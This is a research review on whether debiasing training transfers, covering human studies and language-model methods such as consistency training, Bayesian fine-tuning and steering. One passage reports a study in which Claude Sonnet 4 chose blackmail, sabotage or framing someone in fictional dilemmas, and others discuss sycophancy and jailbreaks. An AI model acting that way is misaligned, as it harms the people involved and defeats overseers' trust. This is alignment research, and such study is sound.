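Most of the improvement lasted for two or three months. The games did better than the videos, but the second game's lead at 12 weeks was small and could be due to chance. The games also took about an hour, twice as long as the videos, so some of their advantage may come from the extra time as well as from the feedback and practice.

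Players reduced their own bias more than people who had watched the first video, but greater knowledge of the biases does not explain the difference. Straight after training, players scored 59 out of 100 on a test of recognising the biases, while the video group scored 69.

### Problems the game did not teach

The first experiment also measured transfer to three kinds of confirmation-bias problem that the game had not taught. Immediately after the game, bias fell by similar amounts on the taught and untaught kinds, with effect sizes (the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes) of 0.78 and 0.79. After eight weeks, the effect sizes were 0.24 on the taught kinds and 0.65 on the untaught kinds.

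Training is unlikely to help most with problems it never covered. People began with different levels of bias on the two sets of problems, and once Morewedge and colleagues allowed for this, they found no clear difference between the sets after eight weeks. Practice on the tests may also have reduced bias, since everyone had answered similar questions twice before. Korteling and colleagues describe a study by Rhodes and colleagues in which some people watched a video unrelated to bias. Eight weeks later, this group was less biased than straight after the video, though it improved less than the people who had played games. Practice therefore probably explains some of the falls in the table too.

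The anchoring results are the least reliable. Answers to the questions meant to measure anchoring were so inconsistent with one another that Korteling and colleagues consider the result meaningless.

Results for other games were more mixed. In one experiment by Rhodes and colleagues, four of five games worked better than a video about the same biases after eight weeks. Their next experiment kept only the three best games, and none of them worked better than the video after 12 weeks. Lee and colleagues found that a game worked no better than a slideshow lecture, although the two together had effects that lasted four weeks. In three of the four studies that Korteling and colleagues counted, playing a game twice worked better than playing it once. The evidence for this kind of training is therefore stronger than the evidence for delivering it as a game.

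### From the game to a business case

*Missing* is also the game that Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge gave to business students, who later had to decide in class whether to enter a car race in dangerous cold. As originally printed, the article by Sellier and colleagues gave trained students a 29 percent lower chance of choosing to race. The journal's current abstract of the article by Sellier and colleagues puts the figure at 19 percent, which matches the shares of untrained and trained students who chose to race:

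(72.2 − 58.8) ÷ 72.2 ≈ 0.19

The absolute difference is about 13 students in every 100. Korteling and colleagues read it as transfer in about 19 percent of the students, but that figure is the relative reduction.

The case differed from the game in content, format and setting. But the stakes were still imaginary, and both took place at the same business school.

The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker than it first appears. Of the students who had played the game up to 11 days earlier, 56.8 percent chose to race, compared with 63.2 percent of those who had played it 43 to 52 days earlier. Sellier and colleagues found no reliable difference and concluded that the effect had not faded. However, the later group had only 57 students, and their rate was 9 points below that of the untrained students, with a standard error of about 8 points. The results are therefore also compatible with no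 effect after six or seven weeks.

In their written reasons, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing, an average of 1.45 compared with 2.07, but not reliably more arguments against it. Korteling and colleagues suspect that the game taught students only to look for evidence against a hypothesis, without reducing their wider tendency to favour their own beliefs. If that were so, we would expect trained students to give more arguments against racing. But people may write down their reasons after they have already decided, so we can't tell from these counts whether the suspicion is right.

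### National risk analysts

Most of these participants were students or members of the public. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested experts who assess threats such as floods, terrorism and nuclear accidents for a European government. They reached more than half of the country's national risk analysts at a single conference. Both tests were completed by 56 analysts and a comparison group of 116 master's students.

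The lesson lasted about 40 minutes and combined a scripted lecture on biases with a group exercise. The exercise was the racing case that Sellier and colleagues had adapted for their hidden test. Before and after the lesson, participants solved puzzles about testing a hypothesis, some on everyday subjects and others on national risks.

The training reduced confirmation bias in both groups and on both subjects, and it helped the analysts about as much as the students. The analysts were less biased from the start, even on the everyday problems, where Heerma van Voss and colleagues had expected no difference. A good deal of bias remained after the lesson. On a scale from 0 to 1, average bias scores were still above 0.35 for the analysts and above 0.45 for the students.

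This study extends the evidence to real experts, but it did not test them on their actual work. The second test came straight after the lesson, in the same room, with questions much like those in the first. There was no untrained group, so practice could again explain some of the improvement. Heerma van Voss and colleagues suggest that such training can improve national risk forecasts, but they did not measure any forecasts.

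The table grades the main tests by their distance from the lesson.

| Test | Content | Format | Setting | Delay | Type of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fong and colleagues, written problems | New, often from another domain | Near | Same session | None | Same rule |
| Fong and colleagues, phone survey | New | Far: spoken questions | Far: disguised, at home | Last week of the course | Same rule |
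| Morewedge and colleagues | New | Near, plus three untaught kinds of problem | Laboratory, then online | Up to 12 weeks | Same |
| Sellier and colleagues | New | Far: business case | Far: disguised, in class | Up to 52 days | Same |
| Heerma van Voss and colleagues, confirmation bias | New, including the analysts' own subject | Different from the case, similar to the pretest | Same session | None | Same |

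The last column is the emptiest because none of these studies trained people against one bias and then tested whether they had become less prone to another that the training didn't cover. The studies therefore don't show whether a game about confirmation bias would also make people more careful about sunk costs.

### What the reviews found

For Korteling and colleagues, training transferred only if people behaved differently in a realistic situation, on a different kind of problem, without knowing that anyone was measuring their bias. All 12 studies they accepted tested retention, but only the one by Sellier and colleagues also tested transfer in this sense. Eleven of the 12 used games or videos, mostly against the same few biases.

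The exception was the study by Aczel and colleagues, which covered a wider range of biases but found an improvement after four weeks only on statistical problems. Of the people who had compared different examples of these biases, 58 percent remembered deciding something differently because of the training, compared with 32 percent of those who had only heard about the biases. However, these memories are poor evidence that people's decisions improved.

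Korteling and colleagues conclude that there is not enough evidence that such training substantially helps people in real life, which is a fair reading of 12 overlapping studies. They go further by linking the scarce evidence of transfer to a theory that biases come from the brain's structure and evolutionary history, which training could hardly change. A single study cannot support that conclusion, especially one that found transfer. Their rules also excluded a relevant 1991 study by Fong and Nisbett on statistical training because it did not measure cognitive biases explicitly, and the phone survey is not among the 12 either. On the other hand, they note that researchers may have tested transfer, found none and never published the result.

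The larger review by Swaryandini and colleagues covers 54 trials and 10,941 students. In the 41 trials behind its average, the benefit was 0.26 standard deviations, enough for the average trained student to do better than about 60 percent of untrained students. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 0.39, so chance is unlikely to explain the benefit. A more serious worry is that the trials had an unclear or high risk of flaws, and there were some signs that trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished.

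This average is much smaller than the effect of 1.11 that Morewedge and colleagues report for their first game after eight weeks, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The game's figure compares people with their own earlier scores, so it includes any benefit from practice, while the average from the trials compares trained students with a control group. The findings on representativeness also differ. Swaryandini and colleagues list it among the biases that seem hard to overcome, but it fell more than any other bias in the second game experiment, possibly because that game taught the statistical rules its test problems required.

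The average of 0.26 also can't show whether far transfer occurs. It covers only the trials that researchers chose to run, and Swaryandini and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the learning transfers beyond the classroom. Barnett and Ceci's objection also applies, because one number can't show whether a lesson fails when the content changes, the setting changes or a year has passed.

The common claim that debiasing training "doesn't transfer" rests partly on real failures and partly on a lack of tests. The failures include the forecasters' overconfidence outside their field and the two survey questions on which a whole statistics course made no difference. Training reliably improves performance on the tasks it targets, and the improvement often lasts for weeks or months. The two disguised tests, the phone survey and the racing case, both found some transfer, though neither compared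 randomly assigned trained and untrained groups over the same period. No study in either group of experiments followed people's actual decisions at work, and Korteling and colleagues think useful evidence would require following people for at least a year.

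## How far training transfers in models

The human studies did not train people against one bias and then test them on another. This test is much easier to run on a language model. Engineers fine-tune the model to resist one biasing cue, then give it problems with cues it was not trained on.

### Training a model to ignore a suggestion

Chua and colleagues used a method called bias-augmented consistency training, in which the model's own answers serve as the lesson:

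1. Give the model a multiple-choice question without any cue, and save the chain of thought and answer it writes.
2. Add a cue to the question that favours one option, picked at random. For example, the user might say they think the answer is B.
3. Fine-tune the model to respond to the question with the cue by writing the reasoning it wrote without the cue.

The model learns to answer as if the cue were absent. The training doesn't require the right answers, because it aims only to make the model's responses the same with and without the cue. The cue suggests a randomly chosen option, so it is sometimes right, and the model has less reason to learn to reject whatever the user suggests.

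Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 10,000 examples in which users suggested an answer, using 64 different wordings. They mixed in 10,000 ordinary requests so that the model would keep following instructions, and tested it on questions from other sources. As a control, they fine-tuned a copy on the model's own answers to questions without such cues. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

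The score is the increase in how often the model picks a particular wrong answer when a cue favours it. GPT-3.5 picked that answer 12.5 percent of the time without a cue and 35.5 percent of the time when a user suggested it, an increase of 23 points. After consistency training the increase was 3 points, a reduction of 86 percent. The table shows the same score for the eight cues that the training left out, except in two rows. The "Are you sure?" row shows how often the model abandoned a right answer, and the row on order shows how often its choice changed when the two answers swapped places.

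| Cue | Original model | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| An earlier example has the wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| A black square marks right answers in the examples, then a wrong one | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| An irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| The outcome of a bet, when the question is whether it was worth taking | 34 | 33 | 25 |
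| A wrong answer already placed in the model's reply | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| An argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| The order of two answers | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

On average, consistency training reduced the effect of the untrained cues by 37 percent, compared with 12 percent for the control, which was fine-tuned on the model's own clean answers. That fine-tuning therefore accounts for about a third of the benefit. Variety in the training also mattered, as the reduction was only 20 percent when Chua and colleagues used a single wording of the suggestion.

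The training also transferred to written reasoning. A copy of the model trained almost entirely on answers without reasoning still showed a 30 percent reduction in bias on the untrained cues when it reasoned in writing.

However, the eight held-out biases are more alike than anchoring and base-rate neglect are. Most of them come from words or marks that favour one option, so the model may have learned only to ignore hints. It did not learn to ignore irrelevant features in general. When Chua and colleagues reworded each question ten times without changing its meaning, the trained model's answers varied at least as much as the original model's. Framing effects also depend on wording, so there is little reason to expect this training to reduce them.

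### Why order resisted

Consistency training needs a version of the prompt without the cue. A developer can delete a user's suggestion but can't remove the order of two answers, since they must appear in some order. Chua and colleagues also point out that order adds no text that a model could learn to ignore. Training on suggestions therefore taught GPT-3.5 nothing it could apply to order, and its choices still changed with the order about half the time.

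To make up for the lack of a clean prompt, a developer could have the model score the two answers in both orders, average each answer's scores, and train the model to choose the answer with the higher average in either order. This would train the model directly against order bias, so success would not show that training against another bias also reduces order bias.

The bias caused by an argument for a wrong answer was almost as resistant to training as order bias. Chua and colleagues suspect the model copied faulty steps from the argument into its own reasoning, which is a different error from leaning towards an option someone has named.

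### The same cue on newer models

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on newer models. It also tested a variant that trains the model's internal state instead of its words, so that the state when reading a question with a cue matches the state when reading the same question without the cue. The table shows how often each model avoided the wrong answer a user suggested.

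| Model | Before training (%) | Trained on its own answers (%) | Trained on its internal state (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion weights | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion weights | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |

Both methods clearly helped the Gemma models. Gemini 2.5 Flash was much less sycophantic to begin with and gained little. Only training it on its own answers made a clear difference.

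Training the models on their own current answers was important. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on answers written by GPT-3.5 instead, it became more sycophantic, and its score on a broad exam that contained no suggestions fell from 90.3 to 66.4 percent.

The test questions were new, but the cue was the same as in training, so these results measure near transfer. The user's suggestion was also always wrong in both training and testing, so the scores could not reveal overcorrection.

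### Right suggestions lose their influence too

Users are often right, so a model should be able to learn from them. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested whether consistency training preserves this ability. They compared four versions of the method, including the two that Irpan and colleagues used, on two small, older models, Gemma 2 (2 billion weights) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion).

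All four made the models less likely to follow a wrong suggestion, but right suggestions lost about as much influence or more. In the clearest test, Gupta and colleagues took questions that the models got wrong on their own and added a cue that named either the right answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of cue on more than half of these questions, and afterwards they followed both far less often. The drop for right cues ranged from 2 percentage points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones, depending on the method and the model.

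The training objective explains this overcorrection. The target is always the answer the model gave without the cue, so the model matches it best by ignoring the cue, whether or not the cue is correct. Gupta and colleagues also tried targets that depended on whether the cue was correct. Models trained on those targets kept more of their response to correct cues but resisted wrong cues less.

The same pattern appears inside the models. Cues influence the answer mainly through a few attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from one word to another. After training, most of the remaining errors still came through these heads, so the training seems to have weakened the cues' influence there without teaching the model which cues should affect its answer.

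Transfer to new cues was weaker than in the earlier experiment. Training Llama on its own answers barely changed its response to five untrained types of cue. The conditions were less favourable, since the models were small, answered with a single letter and had about 1,200 training questions instead of 10,000.

Even the cue used in training kept much of its influence when it appeared elsewhere in the prompt. In training it always came before the question, and when Gupta and colleagues moved it to the end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of the errors it caused. Training with the cue in four positions made the correction work when the cue came at the end as well, but on Llama it halved the benefit when the cue came at the start.

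The version of the training that transferred best to new cues on Gemma also gave the model a tendency to answer D, which it chose on 54 percent of questions that had no cue. A model with this tendency will rarely follow a cue towards A, B or C. When Gupta and colleagues allowed for this, much of the version's advantage disappeared.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the correction lasted by fine-tuning the corrected models further on ordinary instructions. The Gemma models lost between 19 and 45 percent of their improvement. But the original model also followed more cues after the same fine-tuning, and when they subtracted that increase, they found no clear loss. The results for Llama were uncertain.

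### Can training keep the useful part?

Other work suggests that the loss of useful suggestions is a common side effect. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) finds that methods that make models less likely to give in to unsupported pressure often also make them less likely to change an answer because of real evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports the same trade-off in frontier models prompted not to be sycophantic, so fine-tuning is not the only cause. Gupta and colleagues also cite an experiment by Tang and Khanna in which two larger reasoning models, after similar training, agreed less often with users who were right.

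*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by changing what reinforcement learning rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Here the cue favours the right answer as often as a wrong one, and the model earns nothing extra for agreeing with it. Qwen3-4B, a small model, was trained this way only on claims about what most people think, but it also became more resistant to appeals to authority and to distracting text. It kept its performance when the cue was right.

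This is the most promising result on transfer between cues, but it comes from one small model. The training also teaches the model to ignore cues, which is right only when they are uninformative. A cue that is right half the time is no better than chance when there are two options, but it is useful evidence when there are four, and a model that ignores it then makes avoidable errors.

### Learning from an ideal reasoner

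Consistency training teaches a model to disregard something, but correcting base-rate neglect requires teaching it to give a piece of information the weight it deserves. Bayesian teaching tries to do this by training the model to imitate a program that follows Bayes' rule.

Qiu and colleagues (2026) did this with a flight recommendation task. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) describes the task in detail. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one, then learns which flight the customer preferred. The customer's preferences stay the same throughout, and the model has to infer them from these choices.

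The Bayesian program keeps a probability for every combination of tastes the customer might have. After each choice, it shifts probability towards the combinations that fit the choice, and it recommends the flight with the highest expected value. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned one model to copy the program's recommendations, including its early mistakes. They trained another to name the flight the customer preferred.

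In tests by Tsvilodub and colleagues, training a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion weights to copy the program worked better than training it on the true choices. The model matched the program 84 percent of the time after the first kind of training and 69 percent after the second. Before either, it matched the program little more often than the 33 percent expected by chance. The comparison somewhat favours copying, because the score measures agreement with the program being copied.

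Training on the program's recommendations works better than training on the right answers, even though the recommendations are sometimes wrong. In the first round, nobody can know what the customer wants, so the right answer is partly a matter of luck for the model. The program's recommendation depends only on evidence the model has also seen, so it shows more clearly how to use that evidence.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then examined whether the model had learned to reason in a Bayesian way or only to produce similar answers. They could read estimates of the customer's taste from both models' internal states, but more accurately from those of the model that had copied the program. That model also made more sensible mistakes. When it missed the program's first choice, it gave an average probability of 52 percent to the program's second choice and 17 percent to the third. When they entered its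 internal estimates into an exact calculation, the results suggested that its remaining errors came mostly from inaccurate estimates rather than from misusing them. The recommendations of the model trained on true choices did not use all the information it held about the customer.

All these tests use the flight task. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model Qiu and colleagues trained also improved on recommendation tasks with a similar structure. This shows transfer to new content in a familiar format, but it does not show that the model would do better on a breast cancer screening problem.

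Zhang and colleagues tried to teach a broader skill by varying the problems. A language model wrote nearly 15,000 short scenarios about sports, healthcare and general subjects. For each one, it wrote a program that stated the relevant probabilities and, when run, calculated a probability for each possible answer. The researchers then fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2, to reproduce these calculated probabilities.

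Training made the models' estimates much more accurate on patterns of evidence that it had not included, such as a player who usually wins but loses one match. A model trained only on sports also improved on healthcare, though training on all the subjects helped more. The models' answers moved closer to human judgments, and the models did better on seven outside tests of estimation and multiple-choice questions.

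The outside tests matter most here because the right answer on the scenarios is whatever the program calculates, and the program contains a language model's assumptions about the world. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far stronger model, had larger errors on these scenarios than Llama 3 had before training. It may have reasoned badly, or it may have made different but equally reasonable assumptions.

### Exercises against stereotypes

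One research group has taken a training programme for people and adapted it directly for models. The programme concerns social stereotypes, a separate subject from errors in probability or estimation, but it tests whether a human remedy can survive the translation. Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, started from a programme by the psychologist Patricia Devine and colleagues, which combined five exercises and led to a lasting reduction in implicit racial bias. They turned each exercise into three written steps:

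- Stereotype replacement: recognise the stereotype, consider why it may be wrong, and replace it with a fairer statement.
- Counter-stereotypical imaging: recognise the stereotype, imagine someone who defies it, and add concrete details.
- Individuation: attend to the person, gather facts about them, and adjust the first judgment.
- Perspective-taking: adopt the person's point of view, imagine their experience, and use it in the answer.
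- Positive contact: recall a good interaction with a member of the group, describe it, and use it to question the stereotype.

Some of these steps can't mean the same thing for a model, which has no past meetings to recall. Raj and colleagues claim only that the steps are useful as a procedure, not that a model goes through the same process as a person.

The study tested three ways of delivering the exercises. The prompt included a worked example, the model was fine-tuned on 500 worked examples, or the model wrote an answer and then revised it by following the steps. The study compared these with eleven existing methods on three models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, using five tests of stereotyping.

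Guided revision, with or without fine-tuning, had the best average ranking on every model. Fine-tuning alone gave only modest gains on the smallest model, and its gains overall were less consistent than those from revision. The training was short, and longer training might have worked better. Still, the exercises worked best when the model applied them to the answer it was revising. In Fischhoff's terms, this is closer to restructuring the problem than to improving the judge.

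All five exercises had similar effects, so it is doubtful that each works through a different psychological mechanism. Much of the benefit may come just from checking an answer for stereotypes. Asking the model to revise its answer for clarity, without mentioning stereotypes, would help separate the effect of the exercises from that of a second attempt.

Raj and colleagues also tested transfer on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Training on examples about gender reduced bias on other dimensions, such as race and religion, by up to 14.8 percent, though their introduction gives this figure in percentage points. The transfer was to new groups within one type of bias, so it is not evidence that the exercises would reduce anchoring.

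The researchers checked for some kinds of damage by testing the models on common sense and school science. Scores mostly stayed level, while some rival methods reduced bias only by making the models much worse at answering questions. These tests could not show whether the models had begun to ignore relevant facts about a person.

### Reasons and cases

A developer can fine-tune a model only on many examples of the right answer, or can also teach it why the answer is right. The best comparison of the two methods concerns a model's actions rather than its errors of judgment. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which it could reach a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. The model took such an action in 22 percent of runs.

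Researchers first fine-tuned a model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, which reduced the rate of misbehavior only to 15 percent. When they used responses in which the assistant also discussed its values and explained its decision, the rate fell to about 3 percent. The results were similar when each set had 8,000 examples, so the number of examples does not explain the difference.

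The most efficient training data was quite unlike the test. It consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. This data worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas with explanations, using about 1/28 as much text. It also improved behaviour on a separate, broader audit, whereas training directly on dilemmas like those in the test did not improve results on such audits.

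The quality of the reasons seems to matter as well as their presence. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which a model rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's principles more closely, the rate of bad behaviour was 19 percent, even though the unrevised responses also contained advice and explanations.

Anthropic has proposed, as a general explanation, that examples alone don't show which lesson is intended. A model that sees an assistant refuse to blackmail an engineer could learn to respect people's privacy, to avoid threats, or just to be careful with emails about engineers. Written reasons narrow the possibilities. The same ambiguity could explain why models trained on suggested answers learned to ignore correct ones, though nobody seems to have tested consistency training with reasons added.

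The evidence for teaching principles through documents is more mixed. Kutasov and colleagues reduced Claude's rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent by training it on texts about its principles and stories about well-behaved AI systems, and found that such gains persisted through later reinforcement learning. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects of training on documents about aligned or misaligned AI did not extend to more realistic chat and agent tests. The effects it did find tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason.

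### Comparison with the human results

The table shows how these experiments rate on most of the dimensions used for people. It omits setting, because all the results come from tests rather than ordinary use, and replaces delay with further training.

| Training | New content | New format | After further training | New type of bias | Did human research predict the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
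| Chua and colleagues | Yes | Yes, from bare answers to written reasoning | Not tested | Yes for seven related cues, no for order | Yes for content; no human test of new biases |
| Irpan and colleagues | Yes | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Yes |
| Gupta and colleagues | Yes | Weak when the cue moved | No clear loss beyond the original model's | Weak | Only in part for overcorrection |
| Tsvilodub and colleagues | New flights and customers | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | No close human test |
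| Zhang and colleagues | Yes, including a new subject | Yes, on outside tests | Not tested | Not tested | Yes for content |
| Raj and colleagues | Yes, other social groups | Yes | Not tested | Not tested | Yes for the exercises, not for the weak effect of training |
| Kutasov and colleagues (conduct) | Yes | Yes, from advice to action | Yes for documents | Not applicable | In part |

Human research was most reliable as a guide to whether training transfers to new content. People taught the law of large numbers by Fong and colleagues applied it to subjects that the examples had not covered, and models also applied their training to new questions. But examples from the same domain as the test problem gave people no extra help, while the models that Zhang and colleagues trained did better on healthcare when the training included it.

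Consistency training made models give less weight to suggestions even when they were right. A human precedent for this overcorrection is the exercise that Fischhoff and Bar-Hillel retested, which made people give more weight to a piece of information whether or not it deserved any. The original tests of both methods included only problems on which the shift improved answers. The human training studies don't show a comparable overcorrection. After the lesson by Fong and colleagues, people were only slightly more likely to dismiss samples that were large enough.

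Fong and colleagues found that teaching people a rule helped about as much as giving them examples, and that doing both worked best. Cases alone did little for Claude, but the two results aren't directly comparable because each of Fong's examples came with an answer that explained how the rule applied. Those examples were more like the dilemmas with explanations than the ones without. A fair comparison would require giving some people the right answers to everyday problems without explanations, then testing them on new problems.

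## What a model's editable weights make possible

Unlike a teacher working with a student, a language model's developers can repeat one stage of its training with different data, reduce the influence of doubtful ratings before the model learns from them, and alter its internal state while it runs.

### Pretraining or fine-tuning

Earlier findings conflict on where models' biases come from. Kraishan cites one study in which the intuitive errors of older GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT, and another in which instruction tuning added biases that the original model lacked. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can't settle the question, because the fine-tuning data may only bring out a tendency the model acquired in pretraining.

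Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether a model's biases come from pretraining or from instruction data. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the instruction dataset that developers had used to fine-tune each one. They fine-tuned each model on each dataset three times, with different random settings, and scored the 12 resulting models on 32 biases. Models tuned on the same data should have similar scores if the instruction data determined the biases, and models that started from the same pretrained model should have similar scores if pretraining did.

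Pretraining mattered more than instruction data. When each model's 32 scores are treated as a point in space, models with the same pretraining were 1.18 apart on average, compared with 1.33 for models with different pretraining. Models that shared instruction data were 1.24 apart, compared with 1.28 for those that didn't. Llama 2 and Mistral models that other developers had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

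These gaps are small, so even models with the same pretraining differed a lot. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of their pretraining text. It tested only instruction tuning, not training on raters' preferences.

Pretraining may leave a bias that shows only after fine-tuning. On one measure of belief bias, which runs from −1 to 1, two pretrained models both scored close to zero. After fine-tuning on their original data, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning data, most OLMo models still scored below zero and most T5 models still scored above it. Pretraining seems to have influenced how each model responded to fine-tuning, so testing only the pretrained models could have missed the problem.

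Itzhak and colleagues suggest intervening during pretraining, for example by removing harmful examples or tracking bias scores as training proceeds. But a bias that starts in pretraining may still be correctable later. Neither instruction dataset was designed to reduce these biases, so their weak influence is little evidence of how well fine-tuning aimed at a particular bias would work. Consistency training greatly reduced GPT-3.5's response to users' suggestions without changing its pretraining.

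### Discounting biased ratings

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a separate reward model to predict the raters' choices. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. If raters prefer biased answers, the language model learns to produce them.

The usual formula for a rater's choice is

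probability of preferring A to B = logistic(β × (score of A − score of B))

The logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), turns any number x into a probability. β represents how rational the rater is. If A scores 2 points higher than B, a rater with a β of 1 prefers A 88 percent of the time, while a rater with a β of 0 chooses at random. Developers usually give every comparison the same β, which treats raters' mistakes as noise and fails when many raters make the same mistake.

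Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, instead calculate β separately for each comparison:

β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

Here D is the probability, estimated by another language model acting as a judge, that bias influenced the rater's choice. The threshold θ sets how high D must be for a rating to be discounted, and k sets how sharply the discount begins. In the main experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.4. A rating with a D of 0.2 therefore gets a β of almost 1, while one with a D of 0.5 gets about 0.05 and has very little effect on the reward model.

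The judge has to consider the rater's choice as well as the problem. If it discounted every rating of the Linda problem because people often get it wrong, it would also discount the correct ratings. In a small test, models were right 54.6 percent of the time when trained with a judge that considered the choice, compared with 9.4 percent when the judge considered only the problem.

Horter and colleagues used simulated biased raters. Each problem had a biased and an unbiased answer, and the raters preferred the biased one in three out of four comparisons. In the main test, which covered 29 biases, a small Mistral model chose the unbiased answer 42.4 percent of the time before training. Training with a β of 1 throughout lowered that rate to 1.8 percent, while training with the adjusted β raised it to 67.6 percent.

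They also tested whether the training carried over to a different set of anchoring problems. After training on a separate collection of 205 problems covering eight biases, including anchoring, a model got 44.3 percent of 100 new anchoring problems right, up from 37.7 percent. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance. But each problem had only two options, so guessing at random would have scored 50 percent on average. The model may have become better at resisting anchors, or its answers may have become more random.

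The method works only if the judge can recognise the bias. For the 21 types of bias that the judge identified with more than 85 percent accuracy, the adjusted β raised the share of right answers by more than 80 percentage points over training with a fixed β. For the four types on which its accuracy was below 55 percent, the gain was at most 1 point. The method also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias, which the team used to find the types that the judge tended to get backwards and reverse its verdicts on those.

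Most of the ratings were wrong, so much of the information about the right answers must have come from the judge. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random values of β but not with training directly on the judge's preferences, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

Language models used as judges have biases too. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven language models score answers from 1 to 10. All seven gave lower average scores when the researchers added unfavourable cues, such as a note that 87 percent of reviewers found the answer unhelpful. A judge that shares the raters' bias could approve the ratings it was supposed to discount.

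### Steering a model while it runs

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. At each layer of the network, the model's internal state is a long list of numbers called activations. Huang and colleagues recorded these for their matched pairs of prompts, which recommend either trusting or doubting a mental shortcut. They subtracted the average state for the doubting prompts from the average for the trusting ones to get a direction, v. While the model answered new questions, they subtracted a multiple of that direction:

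new state = old state − α × v

The number α sets the strength of the steering, which reduced bias scores by 26 to 32 percent. Qwen lost an average of 19 percentage points across 25 tests of general ability when steered against judgment biases. Its largest loss was 50.5 points, on a test of medical knowledge.

The other model, Llama, lost almost nothing on these ability tests, but Huang and colleagues ran them at a steering strength of 0.1, which reduced bias by only 5 to 9 percent. The large reductions in Llama's bias required a strength of 1.6 to 3.0. The results therefore don't show that Llama can keep its full abilities when its bias is greatly reduced.

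Preliminary trials suggest that it can't. Strengths of 3 to 8 brought the models' bias scores to zero, but accuracy on simple questions had already fallen to zero at a strength of 1. A bias score of zero doesn't show unbiased reasoning when the model can hardly answer at all.

### Reading a bias and causing it

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's activations. In their first attempt, Huang and colleagues trained probes to distinguish biasing prompts from prompts that also contained a debiasing instruction. The probes were more than 99 percent accurate even at the first layer, where the model has done little processing, because they had learned to detect the extra instruction rather than the bias.

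The researchers then switched to matched pairs of trusting and doubting prompts, and the probes were still 97.8 percent accurate on average. They took this as evidence that the models represent the biases internally. But the two prompts in each pair still contain different advice, so the probes may be detecting that advice, whether or not the model follows it.

Directions for sycophancy can have a similar problem. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) points out that a common method compares a model's state when it has to give the answer the user favours with its state when it has to give another. The resulting direction may partly represent the answer itself. The paper instead keeps the answer the same and changes only whether the user states a belief.

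A direction in a model's activations can accurately indicate bias without causing it. To test whether it is a cause, researchers have to change the activations along that direction and check whether this affects the bias more than an equally large change in an arbitrary direction does.

Huang and colleagues ran this check with 100 random directions, which worked about as well as the learned ones. For judgment biases, Llama's score fell by 0.121 with the learned direction and 0.111 with random ones, while Qwen's fell by 0.120 and 0.123, respectively. They tested four families of bias in each of two models, and none of the eight comparisons showed a reliable difference. Huang and colleagues see a small but systematic advantage for the learned directions, but the random ones did better in three of the eight comparisons. The simplest explanation is that any large enough push disrupts the model's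 usual answers, as Fischhoff suspected of his own exercise with people.

Xu and colleagues found stronger causal evidence. Adding their direction made a model score unaltered answers as if they contained an unfavourable cue, and subtracting it brought the scores of altered answers back to nearly normal. Random directions of the same size had at most about a tenth of the effect. A direction taken from a different bias had less than half the effect of the matching one, so the directions were at least partly specific to each bias.

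Xu and colleagues showed that the direction can control the bias, but they don't claim that the bias normally arises through it. They steered small models that were scoring answers, so the results may not apply to errors such as base-rate neglect.

### Persistence, copies and side effects

The effects of debiasing training on people often fade, although Korteling and colleagues found few studies that checked whether they last. A correction to a model's weights stays in place until someone trains the model again.

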